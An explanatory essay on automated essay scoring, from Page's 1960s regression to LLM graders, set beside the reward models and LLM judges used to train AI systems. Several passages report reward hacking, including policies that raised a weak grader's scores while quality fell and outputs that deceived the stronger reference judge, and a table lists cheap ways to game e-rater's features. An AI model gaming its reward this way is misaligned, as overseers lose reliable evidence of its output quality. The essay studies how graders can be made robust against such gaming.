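# What automated essay scoring teaches about AI feedback given as scores or as critiques

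## Essay scorers, AI graders and the problem they share

Automated essay scoring (AES) uses computers to grade essays. Typically, people grade a sample of essays, a statistical model learns to predict those grades from the text, and the model then grades essays that no person has read. Schools and testing companies adopted AES because human grading is slow and expensive.

Companies that train AI systems now do something similar. Much of what they want from a language model, such as a good story or sound advice, has no answer key. So they train a second model to predict which outputs people (or a stronger AI model) would prefer, then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

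The weakness in both arrangements is that a grader that learns to predict human judgments from text will pick up anything that helps the prediction, whether or not readers care about it. Better essays tend to be longer, so length helps predict the score. Someone who wants a high score then finds out what the grader responds to, and it is easier to make an essay longer than to improve it.

Some graders now write an assessment in words before giving a number. Length or rare words might fool such a grader less easily, since it has to say something about the argument. Essay scoring offers about sixty years of experience with the underlying problem, mostly with graders that output only numbers. Experiments on AI graders are recent and few, but they put a grader under far more pressure than a student can.

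### From Project Essay Grade to language models

Project Essay Grade (PEG) began in December 1964 at the University of Connecticut, under the educational psychologist Ellis Page. His 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described the method. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 properties of each text, such as the number of commas and the average word length. A regression then found the weights for these measurements that best predicted the teachers' judgments. The weighted scores correlated .71 with those judgments.

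Page also fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. A table headed "Which one is the Computer?" gave the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, without labeling the computer. The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and readers can't tell from them which judge is the computer.

Page coined two words to distinguish what the teachers cared about from what the program measured. A "trin" is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and a "prox" is something a computer can measure in its place, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The proxes were crude. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, so scrambling the words within each sentence would have left many of the measurements unchanged.

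The project then stalled because students wrote in longhand and personal computers did not exist. "The technology was not there," Page told Education Week (1995). Several systems arrived in the 1990s, including a new version of PEG. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes one of the best known, e-rater, which combines measures of features such as grammar, organization and vocabulary. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test, has used e-rater since 1999.

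Around 2016, researchers began to replace hand-picked measurements with neural networks, which learn from the graded essays what to look for. *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (2016) presented one of the first such scorers. *Deep Learning Architecture for Automatic Essay Scoring* (2022) describes hand-picked measurements as "unnecessary or at least optional". With a neural network, however, nobody can read off a list of what the scorer counts.

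The latest step also removes the need for a large set of graded essays. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) explains that a teacher with no machine-learning expertise can give a general-purpose large language model (LLM) the relevant context and ask it for a grade. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) calls this "LLM-as-a-Judge". AI developers use the same kind of grader, under the same name, when they have a language model grade another model's outputs.

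Large testing programs still rely on engines that learn from human grades. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the engine in Texas was trained on 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests to rescore open-ended reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the latest reviews. These figures are better evidence of schools' distrust than of machine error, because schools choose which scores to contest and human graders had assigned 42% of the corrected scores, although humans review only a quarter of scores overall.

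### Terms, with an example from each field

The *construct* is the quality that a test's designers want to measure. It might be skill in written argument for a school essay, or helpfulness to the user for an AI system. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told their graders to look for precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

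A *surface feature* is a property of a text that is easy to measure and easy to change without improving the text. For example, average word length correlated .51 with the judgments of Page's teachers, but any student can raise it by replacing short words with longer synonyms. In its template for writing grading criteria, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against criteria that an AI model could satisfy with stock formats, "keyword stuffing, excessive length, or superficial element coverage".

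A *construct-irrelevant factor* is anything that changes a score without being part of the construct. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, test how such factors affect a scorer built on language models. The factor could be a filler paragraph in an essay that would fit any topic, or a closing sentence in an AI output that says the output is good.

Surface features and construct-irrelevant factors overlap but are not the same. Spelling errors are easy to count, but a test of written English may properly penalize them. Length is harder to classify because developing an argument takes words. Attali and Burstein note that a scorer that uses only length can agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other, and add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

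A *rubric* is a written set of grading criteria. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one for student responses about a reading passage. It awards 3 points for understanding the complexities of the text, 2 for a partial or literal understanding and 1 for a minimal one. Rubrics in AI training look more like weighted checklists. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the verdicts on all the criteria combine into a single number. A rubric for medical advice might add points for naming the warning signs of an emergency and subtract points for an invented dosage.

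In AI training, a *policy* is the model being trained, whose outputs a grader rewards. Its counterpart in essay scoring is the student. A *reward model* learns to predict which outputs people or stronger models prefer, and its predictions are then used to train a policy. The Texas scoring engine similarly learns to give the score a human would have given, but its output goes on a student's record instead of into a training run. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, small language models learn to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores that a much larger model assigns.

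*Reward hacking* means raising the score without raising the quality it should measure. A student does this by replacing "use" with "utilize" throughout an essay. A policy does it when training pushes its outputs towards whatever the grader overrates. For example, Liu and colleagues trained policies against graders that output only a score, and those graders' rewards kept rising even after a stronger grader's scores for the same policies began to fall.

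### What a critique can do depends on where it comes

Language models generate each word based on the words before it, so a critique can shape the score only if the model writes it first. Otherwise it can only justify the score already given.

Stahl and colleagues wrote a set of prompts for grading student essays. Some prompts asked for an explanation and then a score, and others asked for the score first. Stahl's team put the explanation first in some prompts because earlier researchers had seen models give a wrong answer and then write a justification for it.

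In *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024), four models graded essays and were then asked to explain the grades. Where the rubric depended on a reading passage, the explanations often summarized the student's response without giving a reason for the score. A student might still find such a summary useful, but it is little evidence of how the model arrived at the score.

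A grader that writes its critique first can base the score on it, but it can also write a sensible critique and then give a score that does not follow from it. Putting the critique first may not improve accuracy either. In *FeedEval* (2026), essay scorers that learned to write feedback before the score did worse overall than scorers that learned to give the score first. That result concerns accuracy on ordinary essays, and the effect on resistance to gaming could be different, but it is evidence against assuming that writing feedback first always helps.

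Many of the AI experiments use a *reasoning judge*, a language model that generates reasoning before its verdict. This reasoning can affect the score in the same way a critique-writing grader's critique can, but it need not be an assessment anyone else would want to read.

A critique can also go to the writer as advice, without a score. One essay in Stahl and colleagues' study argues against censorship in libraries but digresses into the student's dislike of rap music. The machine's feedback recommends cutting the digression and adding specific examples. Without a score, the student has no number to inflate, so the main concern is whether the advice is good. But grading the advice brings back the problem of gaming a score. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) trains a language model to score essays and write feedback, using rewards based on rubrics, so the model is itself a policy that could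 learn to exploit its grader.

### Two ways to test a grader's resistance

A *static test* uses a fixed set of texts. Researchers take a batch of essays, alter each one in a way that should not change its quality, and compare the scores. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, patented a procedure of this kind for ETS. With $s$ for the score and $n$ for the number of essays, the result is the mean change:

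$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(\text{altered}_i) - s(\text{original}_i)\right]$$

Suppose that 100 essays average 3.4 on a six-point scale, and that they average 3.9 after researchers append the same empty paragraph to each. Then $\Delta$ is 0.5, meaning the trick raises scores by half a point on average. For a good grader, $\Delta$ should be near zero, or below zero if the alteration makes the essays worse. The average can also hide a problem. If a trick adds a point to weak essays and takes one from strong essays, the mean might not change, but weak writers would still have good reason to use it.

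Static tests take few resources and are easy to interpret, since the researchers know exactly what they changed. But they reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for.

In an *optimization test*, researchers train a policy against the grader. The policy produces several outputs for each prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, a *reference judge*, a stronger grader that gives the policy no rewards, scores the outputs too. If both scores have risen, the work has probably improved. If the training grader's score has risen but the reference judge's has fallen, the policy has found a weakness in the training grader, possibly one that no researcher had imagined.

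A grader can score fixed texts well and still fail when a policy is trained against it. Liu and colleagues measured how closely their graders agreed with the stronger model on 738 ordinary outputs. After the graders had been trained on that model's scores, those that reasoned before scoring agreed with it only slightly more than those that did not. Yet policies trained against the non-reasoning graders ended in reward hacking, while policies trained against the reasoning graders earned very high scores from the stronger model. The experiment shows that agreement on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how well a grader resists being gamed in training. It leaves open whether a well-designed set of altered texts would have predicted the outcome better.

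Optimization tests also have a weakness, because a policy can learn to fool the reference judge too. This happened in the same experiments, where the outputs that the stronger model scored highly had deceived it.

### Where the analogy is weak

Students learn very little about the grader. Most take a given test a few times at most, and they seldom see the scoring model. ETS publishes the scoring guides for the TOEFL writing tasks, but the engine that applies them is proprietary, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026). Test takers receive a single band for the whole writing section, from 1 to 6 in half-point steps. A student who tries longer words on a retake and moves from 4 to 4.5 cannot tell whether the longer words raised the score.

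A policy has no access to the grader's inner workings either, but it receives a reward for every output. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. That comes to at least 1.2 million graded outputs, or nearly ten million if the batch size counts prompts, since the policy generated eight outputs per prompt. The longest runs took about 120 hours.

The feedback is also finer. The policy's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gave to each, rather than a single whole-number score. If a grader gives a 70% probability to a score of 6 and 30% to a 7, the reward is 6.3. If a small change in wording shifts those probabilities to 60% and 40%, the reward rises to 6.4, but a student would see a 6 both times.

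The training algorithm then amplifies such differences. It compares each reward $r$ with the rewards $\mathbf{r}$ of the whole group of outputs for the same prompt:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If seven outputs tie and the eighth is ahead by a tenth of a point, the eighth is reinforced as strongly as if it led by three points. A consistent bias can therefore steer a policy even when it is far too small for any student to notice.

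Students have some ways to narrow the gap, though none comes close to a million graded attempts in five days. They share what works, and tutors see many results. ETS's practice service, Criterion, returns a score at once, so a patient student can experiment with it. People have also written programs to game the scorers, such as BABEL, which generates nonsense essays.

Many students also want to write well for reasons unrelated to the score, and some would be embarrassed to hand in padding that a teacher might read. When a policy is trained, no such motives protect the qualities that the reward leaves out. However, AI developers control both the model that writes and the grader. They can stop the training, read the outputs and replace the grader, and no testing company can do the equivalent with its students.

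If students could exploit a weakness in an essay scorer with a handful of attempts and a half-point scale, a policy training against a grader with the same weakness will very likely find it. But a scorer's record of holding up against students for years is much weaker evidence that it would hold up against a policy.

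## How a machine turns an essay into a score

How easily writers can raise a score without writing better depends on what the scorer measures and how it combines the measurements. Anyone with access to the model can look up both in the older designs, but finding them out in the newer ones takes experiments.

### Page's regression

Page used regression to give a weight to each of his 30 proxes, the measurable stand-ins for the qualities teachers care about, which he called trins. Each weight is the change in the predicted grade, in standard deviations, when that measurement rises by one standard deviation and the other 29 stay the same.

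The largest weight in Page's table, .32, is for essay length in words. Variation in word length is next, at .30. Average word length has a weight of only .12, although on its own it predicted the grades better than essay length did. Its weight is low because it overlaps with other measurements, and the regression does not count the same information twice. Spelling errors have a weight of −.13.

This scorer used only surface features. Page knew this, and argued that grading requires less than understanding does. A translation program must account for every nuance of a text, but a grading program can use a fraction of it and ignore the rest.

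That worked even for qualities that nobody had tried to measure with the counts. In 1966, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 counts predicted the ratings for creativity (a multiple correlation of .71) slightly better than those for mechanics (.69). Counts of commas and prepositions don't measure originality, but the more creative students may also have written longer essays with more varied words, or teachers who liked an essay may have rated it highly on everything. The regression works equally well in either case.

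Page later replied to the worry about coaching in a chapter for Shermis and Burstein's collection *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003). By then PEG typically used 30 to 40 variables. He thought it would be hard to coach a writer on all of them at once, and that a writer who had mastered them all would probably be a good writer anyway. But the score is a sum, so a student can improve it by raising just one heavily weighted variable. In the same collection, Thomas Landauer, Darrell Laham and Peter Foltz, who had developed a competing system, wrote that the number of words accounted for well over half of the variance that Page's measures predicted.

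In another chapter, Leah Larkey and Bruce Croft use the fourth root of the word count, which they credit to Page. Padding an essay still raises its score, but each added word raises it by less than the one before. Going from 250 to 500 words adds about one and a half times as much to the score as going from 500 to 750.

### e-rater V.2

The second version of e-rater still uses a weighted sum, but Attali and Burstein cut the features in it from more than 60 to 10, each tied to something a writing teacher would recognize. The last column of the table, which follows from the definitions of the features, gives a way to improve each measurement without improving the essay.

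| Feature | What the program computes | A way to raise it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors or style faults of each kind, relative to the number of words | Add simple, error-free sentences |
| Organization | How far the essay falls short of a standard five-paragraph plan | Follow a memorized template |
| Development | Average length of the essay's parts, such as main points and supporting ideas | Make each part wordier |
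| Vocabulary | How uncommon the words are | Swap common words for rare ones |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word | Swap short words for long ones |
| Closest score level | The score level whose graded essays use the most similar words | Use words typical of high-scoring essays |
| Similarity to top essays | How closely the words match those of the best graded essays | The same |

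Several of these features need more than counting. The program finds grammatical errors by looking for pairs of adjacent words or parts of speech that are much rarer in edited text than chance would suggest. Organization is measured by a program, trained on human-annotated essays, that labels stretches of text as thesis, main point, supporting idea and so on. It then compares the result with a plan that has an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion. This measure has a maximum, and a fourth main point does not raise it.

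The two vocabulary-matching features treat an essay as a list of weighted words, ignoring their order. A word gets more weight the more often the essay uses it and the fewer training essays contain it. The program makes the same kind of list for the graded essays at each of the six score levels, then computes how closely the essay's list matches each one.

e-rater then standardizes each feature and combines them:

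$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i z_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}_i}{s_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the essay's value on feature $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $s_i$ are that feature's mean and standard deviation. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $a$ and $b$ convert the total to the reporting scale.

Organization and development generally received the highest weights when Attali and Burstein fitted the model to human grades. In the seventh-grade model, organization had 33% of the weight, development 20% and grammar 2%. The two vocabulary-matching features together averaged 15%. *Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency* (Crossley, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) cites a later account in which organization and development together make up 61% of the score.

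Attali and Burstein tried to remove the effect of essay length. They divided each error count by the number of words, because longer essays contain more errors. But they first added 1 to each count to handle essays with no errors, so the longer of two flawless essays gets a lower, better error rate. Padding also helps flawed essays. Four errors in 200 words give a rate of 5/200, or 2.5%, and adding another 200 error-free words halves it.

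Essay length also affects the score through the two features with the most weight. Crossley and colleagues describe organization as the number of discourse elements and development as their length. The number of elements times their average length is roughly the length of the essay. The ceiling on main points weakens this link, but a student who fills out the standard plan with wordy paragraphs scores well on both features.

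### Who should set the weights

Attali and Burstein wanted few features partly because a regression on dozens of overlapping features can give a feature a large weight for one essay topic and none for the next, or even reverse its sign. In Page's table, for example, exclamation marks have a positive weight of .09, even though essays with more of them got slightly lower grades. That weight would be hard to explain to a student, and harder to defend as a standard of good writing.

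Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, also object that regression weights are the ones that best predict the scores of a particular group of readers, and that the features usually have no well-developed connection to a theory of good writing. If those readers gave too much credit for length, the scorer will too. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, likewise warns that scorers trained on human grades can inherit the graders' biases.

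With ten features that people can understand, experts can set the weights instead, which seems to reduce accuracy very little. Attali and Burstein tried a single fixed set of weights, the average across ten groups of essays, and it agreed with human graders about as well as weights fitted to each topic. When many sets of weights predict the grades equally well, experts can't tell from the grades which set is right, so they can choose among them for other reasons.

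One reason to change how a scoring program weights an essay's features is to make padding less effective. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007), a version of e-rater that weighted all features equally was as reliable as the standard version, and its scores correlated significantly less with essay length. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) had ten experts from the writing community suggest weights.

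Still, experts can only weight the features the system has. *Evaluating the Construct-Coverage of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff, 2009) cites factor analyses suggesting that e-rater's features capture low-level aspects of quality, such as sentence complexity and vocabulary, and recommends developing better measures of content and organization. Zhang lists argumentation, critical thinking and factual correctness among the things that scoring systems of the time could not assess directly, so an expert who thinks argument should count for half of the grade has no feature to assign that weight to.

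### Latent semantic analysis

The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which Landauer, Laham and Foltz describe in Shermis and Burstein's collection, gives most of the weight in scoring to content. It uses latent semantic analysis (LSA), which represents a word's meaning by the other words it tends to appear with.

LSA starts with a large body of text on the subject and builds a table of which words occur in which passages. For essays about the heart, the researchers used 94 paragraphs from 26 encyclopedia articles. Singular value decomposition, a technique from matrix algebra, compresses the table so that each word becomes a vector, a list of typically 100 to 400 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "physician", get similar vectors even if they rarely or never share a passage. The vector for an essay is the sum of the vectors for its words.

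To grade an essay, the system finds the graded essays, usually ten, whose vectors point in the most similar direction. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The quality score is the average grade $g_j$ of those essays, with the most similar ones counting for more:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}_j)\, g_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}_j)}$$

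A separate quantity score, based on the length of the essay's vector, is meant to reflect how much relevant content the essay contains. A regression combines the two scores with measures of style and mechanics. Content accounted for 70% to 80% of the prediction.

Landauer and his coauthors argued that content would be harder to fake than word count and more likely to encourage useful study. This is partly right, because a student who has never heard of a ventricle will not produce the vocabulary of a good essay about the heart. But the content score comes from a sum that ignores word order, so it measures whether the right words are there, not whether the student has combined them into true statements. An essay that says the heart pumps blood to the lungs gets the same content score as one that says the lungs pump blood to the heart.

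Padding can also raise the quantity score. If a student pasted a second copy of an essay below the first, a plain sum of word vectors would keep its direction and double in length. LSA normally takes logarithms of word counts, so the gain would be smaller.

One result from the heart essays suggests that LSA scores reflected more than knowledge of the heart. The researchers separated topic-relevant words from neutral ones, such as function words and general adjectives. The relevant words predicted the human grades much better, but the neutral words alone still had a statistically significant correlation with the grades. Students who know more about the heart may also write differently in general, and a scorer fitted to grades can use that difference.

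The method also needs similar essays for comparison. It did well even on children's stories, where almost any plot was possible. Landauer and his coauthors suggested that a large pool of graded stories would contain good and bad examples of nearly every approach. They conceded that a few unusual answers might still get the wrong score, although human readers disagreed about those too.

### Neural networks and language models

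A fine-tuned neural scorer starts with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. The model converts an essay $e$ into a vector $\mathbf{h}(e)$, and a final layer converts that vector into a score:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}(e) + b$$

During training, an algorithm compares $\hat{y}$ with the human grade and adjusts the network to reduce the error, often measured as the squared difference. It jointly adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and the many parameters that produce $\mathbf{h}$, so the network learns both what to measure and how much each measurement should count. Unlike LSA, the network can take word order into account, so it can in principle distinguish the true sentence about the heart from the false one.

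But the training rewards only accurate prediction, so the network can also learn to represent length. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work in which repeated text still raised the scores given by transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

A prompted language model grades essays without first being fitted to a set of essay grades. It receives instructions, a rubric and the essay, sometimes with a few graded examples, and generates a score. According to Walsh and Ivan, such systems are often less accurate than fine-tuned ones. Without the fitting, the grader can't pick up a correlation between length and grades from such a set, but it could still favor long or polished text because of its earlier training. The essay is also part of the same text as the instructions, so a student can include a sentence addressed to the grader, which would have been pointless with e-rater.

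Walsh and Ivan's own scorer uses a language model to check each response for certain features, then combines the results into a score using a regression with visible weights. The test measures personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be, and the student has to say how they could have worked better with the group. The language model looks for behaviors such as suggesting ways to manage differences. The researchers built the system from 26,571 responses that trained people had rated from 1 to 5.

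The arithmetic resembles e-rater's, but the inputs are much closer to Page's trins. A language model can judge whether a student has proposed a way to resolve a conflict, which is impossible to tell from counting commas. If length is not one of the features, padding can raise the score only by changing one of the language model's judgments. In Walsh and Ivan's tests, most kinds of padding did not raise scores, though a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised them slightly.

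A formula computes the hybrid's score from its judgments, so the score also cannot contradict them the way a score can contradict a written critique. But the judgments are as hard to inspect as any other language model output. For example, a visible weight on "resolves conflict" is not much use if the model finds conflict resolution in any response that contains the word "compromise".

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

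Suppose a scorer has four standardized features, with weights of 0.4 for length, 0.3 for vocabulary, 0.2 for correctness and 0.1 for organization. These numbers are invented. A student takes an average essay and adds filler until it is 1.5 standard deviations longer, leaving the other features as they were. The weighted sum rises by

$$0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$$

and the essay is no better. If the student had instead improved the organization by 1.5 standard deviations, which is real work, the gain would have been 0.15.

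The effect on the reported score can be larger than 0.6. A weighted sum of features that aren't perfectly correlated varies less than the features do, so a program has to stretch the scale for its scores to vary as much as human grades. In Attali and Burstein's data, human grades on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.3. With scores stretched to match, the filler would add about 0.8 points if the four features were perfectly correlated and about 1.4 if they were uncorrelated.

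The weight of 0.4 need not be a mistake. In the essays used to fit the model, length may have been an excellent guide to quality, because skilled students had more to say and wrote longer essays, which also earned better grades. A regression can use this pattern without any information about its cause. Filler adds length without adding skill, but few of these students padded their essays, so the data contained little evidence of how padding affects grades. Page acknowledged that, on one large set of essays, his group had tested PEG only with "good-faith" efforts. Those students wanted high scores, but they were not writing for a formula.

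Padding makes essay scores misleading when students pad by different amounts. Suppose an essay's length is the sum of skill and padding, which are independent, and skill has a standard deviation of 1. If padding has a standard deviation of 0.5, length correlates .89 with skill. If only some students learn to pad and the standard deviation of padding rises to 2, the correlation falls to .45. If every student added the same amount, the correlation and the students' ranking would not change, and the testing company could subtract the extra.

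Some features are easier to game than others, meaning that a writer can do better on them without improving the essay. Length is easy to game because the easiest way to write a longer essay is to add filler. Spelling is harder because the easiest way to have fewer errors is often to correct them, which makes the essay better on a test of written English. So when two sets of weights predict human grades equally well, there is a good case for the one that puts more weight on features that are harder to game.

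If a scorer uses a weighted sum, a testing company can calculate how many points filler would add before any student tries it. A neural scorer has no separate weight for length, so someone has to pad some essays and compare their scores before and after.

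## How essay scorers are validated, and what agreement misses

Validating an essay scorer means showing that its scores measure writing skill. Most studies have instead tested whether the machine gives essays the same scores as human graders do. Agreement is much easier to check, but it is a good substitute only if the human scores measure writing skill and the essays in the study resemble the ones the machine will later grade.

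### Measures of agreement

*Exact agreement* is the percentage of essays to which two graders give the same score. *Adjacent agreement* is the percentage to which they give scores one point apart, and researchers often report the sum of the two. These percentages can overstate how well graders agree because they include agreement by chance. Two graders who picked scores from 1 to 6 at random would agree exactly on 17% of essays and come within a point on 44%.

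The correlation between two graders' scores shows how consistently they rise and fall together. It doesn't measure severity, a grader's tendency to score everything low or high.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard statistic in research on essay scoring. It compares the graders' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the form that *DSBench* (2024) gives for an essay-scoring contest,

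$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got score $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $N$ is the number of score levels. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two graders' scores were unrelated but each grader gave each score just as often. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

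Suppose a human gives eight essays the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and a machine gives each essay one point more. The correlation is 1. Exact agreement is 0%, but every pair of scores is within a point. The average squared disagreement is 1. It would average 2 if the machine's scores were matched with the human's at random, so QWK is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The same machine therefore looks perfect, useless or mediocre, depending on the statistic. Some algebra shows what goes into QWK:

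$$\kappa = r \cdot \frac{2 s_h s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar{h} - \bar{m})^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and machine scores, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ are their means. A low QWK can come from ranking the essays differently, from being too severe or lenient, or from spreading the scores too widely or narrowly, and the number alone doesn't reveal which. The cost of severity also depends on the scale. In the example, one extra point cuts QWK in half, but if the scores had a standard deviation of 3, the same extra point would leave it at .95.

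Vaughn and Justice (2015) noted in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* that several prominent machine-learning contests had used QWK, including two on scoring student writing, even though little was understood about its mathematical properties.

### How much agreement is enough

Testing companies need a rule for deciding whether a scorer is good enough to use. The best-known guidelines come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three thresholds from them that are in wide use:

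- QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least .70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be less than .10 below agreement between two humans.
- The machine's average score should be within .15 standard deviations of the human average.

The value .70 was chosen because at that level the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human scores (.70² = .49). The third rule catches differences in severity that a correlation would miss. The machine in the example would fail it badly, because one point there is 1.4 standard deviations.

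Williamson, Xi and Breyer also asked for evidence that a scorer's results relate to independent measures of the skill, generalize across tasks and test forms, and have acceptable consequences for different groups of test takers. Unlike agreement, these criteria have no simple numerical threshold. Agreement remains a routine part of official evaluations. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024), for example, lists exact agreement and QWK among its metrics.

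### Comparing scores with other evidence of writing skill

An early study of e-rater did look at independent measures. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) used essays that prospective graduate students had written for research on the GRE, an admissions test. About 1,700 participants each wrote two essays at a test center. They also supplied two papers from their college courses, their grades in courses that required a lot of writing, and an account of their other successes as writers.

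Two trained readers agreed exactly on 68% of the essays and came within a point on 99%. E-rater and a reader agreed exactly on 48% and came within a point on 94%. The next table shows how the scores correlated with some of the outside evidence for the roughly 900 participants who wrote one essay of each of the test's two types.

| Outside evidence | One reader | Two readers | e-rater | One reader and e-rater |
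|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course papers, graded by trained readers | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| Grades in writing courses | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| Self-comparison with peers | .24 | .29 | .17 | .25 |
| Overall grade average | .18 | .20 | .17 | .20 |
| Accomplishments, such as publications | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

All of the correlations are modest, partly because the outside evidence is unreliable. For instance, when participants compared their writing with their peers' on two occasions, the answers correlated only .19. Powers and colleagues took the similar pattern of correlations for human and machine scores as evidence that both reflect similar aspects of writing skill.

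E-rater did worse than a single reader on almost every measure, and adding it to one reader helped less than adding a second reader. For the course papers, which are the most direct evidence of writing skill in the table, adding e-rater to one reader raised the correlation from .31 to .33, while adding a second reader raised it to .38. For grades in writing courses, though, e-rater was nearly as useful as a second reader. E-rater was at a disadvantage because the researchers had only 101 to 149 essays per prompt, and its developers considered 250 the minimum for training.

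Powers and colleagues justified such studies by noting that human and machine scores might agree because both respond to something irrelevant to good writing. They gave essay length as a possible example in early systems. The same concern applies to every study of agreement.

### The 2012 demonstration

The study that did most to publicize automated scoring measured only agreement. The Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which used 22,029 student responses from six states, in eight sets. Nine vendors, including ETS and Pearson, trained their engines on 60% of the responses. In 2012 Mark Shermis, an education dean at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner reported how the engines performed on 4,343 other responses. They concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human ones, and a university press release described "virtually identical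 levels of accuracy". A second contest was open to any software developer. Shermis summarized the results in a 2014 article, and the responses the organizers released are still a standard benchmark.

The most persistent critic was Les Perelman, who had directed a writing program at MIT. His *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), which he had first circulated by 2013, reanalyzed the published results. The table compares the agreement between two human readers with the agreement between the median vendor and the official score. Set 2 appears twice because the readers gave it two scores.

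| Set | Exact: two readers | Exact: median vendor | QWK: two readers | QWK: median vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .64 | .44 | .73 | .78 |
| 2 (content and style) | .76 | .68 | .80 | .70 |
| 2 (conventions) | .73 | .66 | .76 | .66 |
| 3 | .72 | .69 | .77 | .72 |
| 4 | .76 | .65 | .85 | .76 |
| 5 | .59 | .68 | .74 | .81 |
| 6 | .63 | .64 | .74 | .76 |
| 7 | .28 | .12 | .72 | .77 |
| 8 | .29 | .16 | .61 | .68 |

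The median vendor beat the readers on two of the nine scores by exact agreement and on five by QWK. On set 1 it did much worse by exact agreement but better by QWK, which can happen when a machine makes many small errors and few large ones.

Perelman's main objection was that the study compared the readers with each other but compared the machines with an official score derived from the readers' scores. In four essay sets, the official score was the higher of the two readers' scores. A machine trained on such scores can learn to score higher to match them, which a reader judging the essay has no reason to do. Even when the official score is a sum or average, it contains less random error than one reader's score, so it is easier to agree with.

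### What noisy scores allow

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, worked out how large that second advantage is. In Uto's model, a reader's score is the sum of a true score, meaning the average that many readers would give, and a random error. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance in one reader's scores that comes from true scores. Averaging two readers cancels some of the error and raises this share to

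$$\rho_2 = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If the graders are equally severe and use the scale in the same way, three results follow:

- Two readers have a QWK of about $\rho$ with each other.
- A machine that makes errors as large as one reader's has a QWK of about $\sqrt{\rho\,\rho_2}$ with the two-reader average.
- A machine that predicts true scores perfectly has a QWK of about $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ with that average.

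With $\rho$ at .75, these come to .75, .80 and .93. Uto's averages for the eight ASAP sets are almost the same. A machine exactly as good as one reader will therefore appear to outperform the readers by about .05.

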